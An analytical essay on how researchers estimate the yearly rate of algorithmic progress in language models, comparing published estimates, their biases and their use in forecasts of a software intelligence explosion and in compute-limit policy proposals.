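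The natural way to measure the gain is to estimate how much compute the 2025 recipe would need to match the 2026 model. If it would need 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this.

The company should instead train the new recipe with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP to find out what it would have achieved without extra compute. This smaller model performs worse, and the 2025 recipe would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the gain is now 2.5.

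The difference is small because only one year of compute growth separates the two calculations. Measuring an old discovery over a longer period gives a much larger bias. In another of Davidson's examples, a method is worth a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it and a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold. A company that measures progress every year avoids most of this bias, because last year's recipe already includes the method. As training runs grow, the method's rising value makes the old recipe's curve steeper, and the calculation correctly leaves that increase out of the new recipe's gain.

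A rough calculation from the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggests that if compute grows fivefold in a year, the gain from the retro Transformer to the modern one rises by less than 10%. In a year when a company switched from LSTMs to Transformers, the gain would rise by a factor of about 1.9. Yearly measurement therefore works well except in years with a change as large as the Transformer.

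Davidson's reassurance applies to companies that can compare their own recipes, and even for them it depends on a guess about how they measure progress. Outsiders who use the capability index don't have last year's scaling curve. They apply a slope from an older model family to several years of models, so the bias can build up. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question. In the example, training the 2026 recipe at the 2025 scale would take a third of the compute used for the 2026 model.

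### Predicting progress at fixed compute

The distinction matters most in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms so quickly that capability accelerates without more chips. Davidson and Houlden simulate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by holding compute constant and letting only software improve.

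Many such models depend on a quantity called r, which researchers commonly estimate as:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because algorithmic improvements raise the AI researchers' productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows down if r is below 1. The algorithmic residual supplies the numerator of r, but the historical residual comes from years when training compute grew several-fold a year, while the scenario assumes that compute barely grows.

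In Davidson's example, the two gains are 0.52 and 0.40 OOMs, so the usual calculation overstates r by a factor of about 1.3. Davidson considers this kind of drag minor. It would still matter if r were close to the threshold, since a measured value of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9 when corrected.

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation has the same problem. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the recent gain per point was at most about 9%. The 15% threshold is based on the assumption that a gain in algorithms raises capability as much as an equal gain in compute. If algorithmic gains raised capability half as much at fixed compute, the threshold would be about 31%.

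#### How much slower past progress would have been

Forethought uses the original version of the Gundlach paper to estimate progress with and without growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency at the compute frontier rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so without another change of that size, progress at fixed compute would be even slower.

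The 13-month estimate is not a forecast. Today's largest training runs use at least a hundred million times more compute than 10¹⁸ FLOP. A company that stopped enlarging its runs would keep the benefits of scale that its recipes already have, and it would benefit immediately from any new method that works at that size. The estimate shows that the historical residual is a poor guide to progress at fixed compute, but it does not establish the right rate.

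Commenters on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* draw opposite conclusions from the same finding. One argues that without the two large changes, the remaining improvements look small and may already show diminishing returns. On this view, software progress would soon run out without more compute. Another replies that if two changes produced 91% of the gains (the figure in the paper's first version), nobody can say what a third such change would do.

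Forethought's essay makes the second argument more carefully. If each scale of compute makes a different set of improvements possible, past rates of improvement are a weaker guide to future rates, which could be higher or lower. An explosion that began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP could use methods that do not work at 10²⁷ FLOP. This is a reason for greater uncertainty, but the essay offers no evidence that such methods exist.

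#### Finding the improvements in the first place

Retraining a new recipe at last year's compute corrects only part of the bias, because it shows how well a known recipe works on a smaller budget but not whether researchers would have found it without larger experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast discussion between Davidson and James Tillman, raises this problem for automated researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, more AI researchers would each have less compute for experiments.

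A scale-dependent improvement may look useless in a small test. Researchers can test the same idea at several small sizes and extrapolate, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but the wide range in their results shows that this can be very unreliable. Larger experiments make such improvements easier to recognise. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

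#### Limits on training compute

Some policy proposals would hold training compute fixed by law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. It also assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. This assumption is part of its case for restricting research on algorithms.

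At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under the limit in a little over four years. If the compute requirement halved only every 13 months, it would take about seven years. Scale-dependent gains would therefore make a limit on compute last longer, and Forethought concludes that they weaken the case for also banning algorithmic research. They have the opposite implication for plans such as *AI 2040*, because larger training runs would make new scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to find. That plan would let runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

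## Comparing published estimates of the residual

Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They are based on different measures of capability, different years and different ways of counting compute, so their average would mean little.

The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which tracked the compute needed to reach fixed scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models while allowing for differences between developers. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on the timelines of the AI 2027 scenario, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have each given an overall judgement based on several kinds of evidence.

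| Estimate | Capability measure | Years covered | Compute counted | Post-training | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Text-prediction error | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Left out | 3× (1.5–64) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Gains included, compute mostly not | 6× (2–50) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR's time horizon | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Gains included, compute mostly not | 3.5× (2–37) |
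| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Fixed scores on the Artificial Analysis index | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Gains included, compute mostly not | 16× median, 57× mean; best guess 20× (2–200) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test | Late 2022 to early 2025 | Pre-training, plus fine-tuning where known | Reasoning models left out | About 3.5× |
| Lifland, 2025 | Judgement from several measures | Recent years | General trend of 4.5× a year | Partly included | 6.3× |
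| Ho of Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from several measures | Recent years | All training | Gains and compute included | 10× (2–50) |

The bracketed ranges are of different kinds. The ranges for the 2024 study and for Whitfill and colleagues are 95% statistical intervals. The range for Ho and colleagues' index is Ho's later summary of the intervals from three model families. Scher and Ho give 80% ranges for their own beliefs.

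### Using time horizons instead of an index

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues put it in the place of the capability index:

residual = (growth of log horizon / elasticity) − growth of log training compute

The elasticity has the same role as the index slope. It is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when a developer uses 1% more training compute with the same recipe.

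The researchers estimated it from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They had direct results on METR's tasks for the Llama models, though the testing was less careful than METR's usual standard, and they inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well over about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, but the lines flattened at the top.

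The flattening may have occurred because Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, which left the largest with too little for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that, according to the Chinchilla scaling law, could have reached the same prediction error. This improved the fit and gave an elasticity of 0.454, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.1's curve on the ECI also flattens between its two largest models, and the same adjustment might straighten it.

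The resulting residual is 1.265 natural-log units a year, or a factor of 3.5. This figure can be roughly reconstructed. Doubling every seven months is growth of 1.19 log units a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, or 14-fold annual growth in effective compute. Subtracting 1.265 leaves 1.35 for training compute, or about 3.9-fold growth a year.

The upper end of the interval is so high because the calculation divides by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same horizon trend and compute growth would give a residual of about 14.

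The choice of years matters as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a newer METR figure, in which the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. With an elasticity of 0.454, this implies that effective compute grew 70-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the residual would be about 16-fold a year. This assumes that an elasticity estimated from two families of 2024 models also applies to today's reasoning models, which nobody has tested.

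#### Forecasting with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues also wanted to know what would happen to time horizons if companies could no longer increase their compute so quickly. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute that companies use for experiments, and that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a short adjustment, this gives:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experiment compute

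Here λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

On a simple reading of the residual, algorithms would keep improving 3.5-fold a year whatever happened to compute, and halving the growth of training compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter, rather than the original estimate of 50%. Adding human researchers to the original model as a separate input that keeps growing gives a slowdown of 45%.

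Their forecast therefore takes the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth at OpenAI, without using the 3.5, and applies it to OpenAI's reported spending plans, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. Models would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years. If the elasticity also falls as compute grows, delays get longer. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, the delay increases from two years to seven.

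These dates depend on the assumption that compute limits research more than labour does, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. They are also projected from the older, slower horizon trend. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days until compute slows, models will reach these lengths much earlier.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Scher measured catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how fast better recipes would improve the best models for a given growth in compute. Researchers can measure catch-up progress directly from released models. Estimating frontier progress requires a guess about what an old recipe would have achieved with more compute, so Ho et al. and Whitfill et al. need slopes from model families.

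The two rates would be equal if every developer adopted each new recipe at once and each recipe reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. In practice, followers have an advantage because they can train on a leader's outputs, know that the capability is possible, and often know roughly how the leader achieved it.

The way researchers measure catch-up also tends to raise it. They start from the first model to reach a score, even if its recipe was wasteful, and end with the most efficient of many later models. Suppose recipes improve fivefold in a year. The first model to reach some score used twice the compute that the best recipe of its time required, and a year later another model uses distillation to halve the compute that the best recipe then requires. Measured catch-up is then 5 × 2 × 2, or 20-fold.

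Catch-up could also be slower than frontier progress. If returns to extra compute diminish sharply at the frontier, the old recipe might need an enormous amount of compute to match a better one.

#### How Scher got 16 and 60

Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 13 scores, from 5 to 65, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Scher then fitted a line to those models' compute and release dates to estimate how much the compute needed to reach that score fell each year. Only one model qualified at 65, too few to fit a line, so Scher obtained rates for 12 scores.

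The rates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. The figure of 60 is rounded from 57, which comes from a weighted average of the rates' logarithms. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave none to the highest scores, whose data covered less than two months.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Many people believe that Meta and xAI used huge amounts of compute on these models to make up for inefficient training recipes, so later models could easily match them with far less compute. Shah suggested giving separate rates for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

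Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the fall in the average was large for removing only two models.

Shah's broader objection, that such a wide spread of results shows the method is unreliable, is harder to answer. The 30,000-fold rate comes from a score of 45, which Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach. Leaving out that score lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. When Scher also included less certain compute estimates, which brought in Grok 4, one score gave a yearly fall by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. The median of 16 is much less sensitive to such results, so it summarizes Scher's data better.

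Scher also compared two Alibaba models as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute instead of 8.6 × 10²⁴. At that rate, the training compute needed falls by a factor of about 47 a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, and Alibaba has said it used distillation for Qwen3. Some of the saving in training compute therefore came from extra compute elsewhere.

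Scher deliberately includes distilled models because followers can learn from existing models. This is the right choice for predicting when smaller developers will reach a known capability, but it makes the rate a poor guide to how fast the leaders would advance with fixed compute, since they have no stronger model to learn from.

Despite their dispute, Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, 13 times less. Shah thought even this reduction would overstate real catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks.

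### When developers have different recipes

Many estimates come from regressing performance on compute and release date. This assumes that all developers are equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias an estimate upward or downward.

Whitfill uses a simplified version of the 2024 study's equation, in which prediction error depends on the amount of training data, D:

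log error = constant − β × log D − g × year − β × ε

The rate of algorithmic progress is g / β. The last term, ε, is how much better a developer's recipe is than the average for that year. The regression leaves it out because nobody can observe it. If developers with better recipes also use more data, the regression attributes their advantage to the data, so β comes out too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. Both errors reverse if those developers use less data because they can compete without more.

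The same thing can happen with an index slope. Suppose effective compute grows 25-fold a year and training compute grows 5-fold, so the true residual is 5. Two companies release models on the same day, and one company's recipe is twice as efficient. If that company also uses ten times as much training compute, its model has 20 times the effective compute. An analyst who attributes the whole lead to the tenfold difference in training compute will estimate a slope that is 30% too steep and a residual of 2.4. If the company with the better recipe instead uses a tenth of the other's training compute, the estimated slope will be 30% too shallow and the estimated residual will be 20.

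Whitfill found evidence that the 2024 study's error may be large. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the recipe fixed give a β of about 0.37, but the study's regression gave about 0.04. If the whole difference were bias, the study would have overstated progress by a factor of about nine.

This factor applies to the logarithm of the yearly gain, so a threefold gain would shrink to the ninth root of 3, or 1.13, an improvement of 13% a year instead of 200%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the experiments and the study could disagree for many other reasons. Epoch AI's Ho, who led the 2024 study, said the objection was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

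Estimating the slope from families with a fixed recipe avoids this bias, but the trend in recipe quality can still be misleading if the mix of developers in the sample changes over time. Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or data from cases where a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its skill.

#### A regression that separates developers

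Mertens and colleagues deal with part of the problem by giving each large developer its own term. They model the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro as a function of training compute, release period and developer. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, and models from the last period score 0.69 higher than models from the first period trained with the same compute. The ratio of the second effect to the first is 0.88 OOMs, or a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency that developers shared.

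The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain averages about 3.5-fold a year. But the estimated gain was not steady. Models from the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, had already gained 0.70, so the regression shows no shared progress after that. Among the large developers alone, the gain is only about 2.2-fold over the whole window and is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

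The differences between developers are much larger. Microsoft's models performed as well as small developers' models would have with 60 times as much compute, while for DeepSeek the factor was 2.3. Microsoft's lead probably comes partly from its Phi models, whose training data included text written by larger models. Even within a single company, the most efficient tenth of models used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth. This supports Whitfill's argument that release date is a poor stand-in for recipe quality.

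Mertens and colleagues also find that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which seems to conflict with a residual of 6 or 10. One reason for the apparent conflict is that the share explained by compute depends on how much compute grew. In their data, training compute at the frontier rose about 5,000-fold, so a 7.5-fold efficiency gain is only 19% of the combined growth in compute and efficiency on a logarithmic scale. If compute had risen tenfold, the same gain would have been 47%.

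The 5,000-fold rise is doubtful. It is measured from Llama 2-70B to GPT-4.5, although GPT-4 was already out and led the ECI when Meta released Llama 2. It also relies on an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is 7 to 33 times higher than chip counts and training time suggest. With those lower estimates and the same slope, compute would still account for 1.7 to 2.3 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds. Compute was therefore probably the main cause of this improvement, but the study leaves out reasoning models, whose gains came much less from larger training runs.

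In the same data, compute requirements fell much faster below the frontier. The smallest model from a large developer that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, used 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. With small developers included, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold.

### Two overall judgements

In May 2025, Lifland combined several comparisons to estimate a factor of 6.3 a year. The compute needed for a fixed performance seemed to fall by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year on text prediction and some knowledge tests, and by more than 10 in mathematics and coding. Lifland settled on about 4, then raised it to the power 4/3 to allow for improvements that help more in large training runs, which gives 6.3.

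If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms contribute a further 6.3-fold, algorithms supply 55% of progress (log 6.3 / (log 6.3 + log 4.5)). Without the adjustment for scale, their share would be 48%. Lifland was very unsure how large the adjustment should be. The adjustment makes sense for comparisons between small models, but comparisons near the frontier already include the gains it adds.

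Ho informally thought at the time that algorithms accounted for about half of progress, which is a factor of 4.5 a year assuming the same growth in compute. By February 2026, Ho's best guess, which counts all training compute, had risen to a factor of 10 a year.

Effective compute grows 26-fold a year in Ho and colleagues' index. An algorithmic residual of 10-fold a year is consistent with this if training compute grew about 2.6-fold a year. That rate of training compute growth is plausible for the most capable models of 2023 to 2025, though it is much lower than the general trend.

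Different methods all suggest a gain of several times a year, which Ho finds somewhat reassuring, but the estimates share much of their evidence. Scher, Whitfill and colleagues, and Ho and colleagues all rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and Llama 3.1 helps set the slope in two of the three analyses. An error in either source would affect several estimates in the same direction.

### How later work in 2026 uses these rates

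Much of the work published since then adopts existing rates instead of measuring new ones. To judge whether AI research could accelerate without more compute, Tadepalli assumes that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%. The 46% is 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50), where 1.27 log units is Whitfill and colleagues' residual and 1.50 log units is compute growth of 4.5 times a year. Cross-checks using Ho and colleagues' index and the 2024 study give 52% and 40%, respectively.

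Tadepalli applies this share to the faster horizon growth since 2023, although the share comes from the slower trend since 2019. If the elasticity and compute growth stayed the same, software's share of the faster growth would be about 65%, still within the range.

This matters little for Tadepalli's result. Uncertainty about the share accounts for only 1% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs in the model, while the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45%. The central value for that rate is 0.92 log units a year, or a factor of 2.5, and it mainly describes the falling cost of running models at fixed performance. Half the weight goes to an estimate from inference prices, and the other half to three estimates from training, including the scale-independent gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The explosion occurs in none of the simulations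 with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts algorithmic progress at 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. This range matches the original interval of the 2024 language-model study, a halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which updated data later widened.

Some newer evidence comes from public competitions to train small models as efficiently as possible. One uses nanoGPT, a language model, and the other uses an image-recognition model for the CIFAR-10 test. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on whether AI has sped up discovery, found no clear acceleration in either series of records, even though AI systems contributed to some of them. METR finds this puzzling because AI systems do so well on individual optimisation problems. The records give no reason to raise older estimates, but they may not reflect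 what companies are finding at much larger scales.

### A checklist for quoted rates

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The 3 is a pre-training estimate for 2012 to 2023, and the 60 is Scher's average for catch-up in 2023 to 2025. The higher rate would cut a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ in just over one year, compared with more than four at the lower rate. Before using any such figure, a reader can ask:

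- Is it the residual or the growth of effective compute? *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a factor of 10 a year for effective compute, including growth in physical compute of about 4. That leaves only 2.5 for algorithms, whereas Ho's 10 is for algorithms alone.
- Is it a rate or a share? A share of progress can't be converted into a yearly rate without the growth of compute over the same period.
- Does it describe catch-up or frontier progress? Catch-up rates suit questions about when smaller developers will reach existing capabilities. They are usually too high for predicting how fast the leaders would advance if their compute stopped growing.
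- Which capability and which years does it cover? Gains in mathematics and coding have been faster than gains in predicting text, and measurements that end in 2023 miss reasoning models entirely.
- Which training compute did the researchers subtract? It should cover the same models as the capability scores, and the source should say whether it includes post-training. If it counts operations actually performed, better use of the chips appears as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this hides much of the engineering needed to keep ever larger clusters running efficiently.
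- How do they know the compute of closed models? Estimates based on benchmark scores hide algorithmic progress, and leaving out models without estimates can raise or lower the result.
- Where does the slope come from? Cunningham and colleagues use about 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, which is 15 points per OOM. With the index rising 14 points a year and compute growing fivefold, the residual would be 1.7. Llama 3.1's current slope of 10 gives 5.
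- Does the result include distilled models, or scores from settings that use more compute per answer? Both can make training look more efficient than it was.
- At what scale did the researchers measure the gain, and against which older recipe? A gain measured in very large runs may be much smaller for a developer with little compute.
- What does the interval leave out? Many intervals treat the slope or the compute estimates as exact. Removing one model, or changing the first year of data, is a simple way to see whether the rate holds up.
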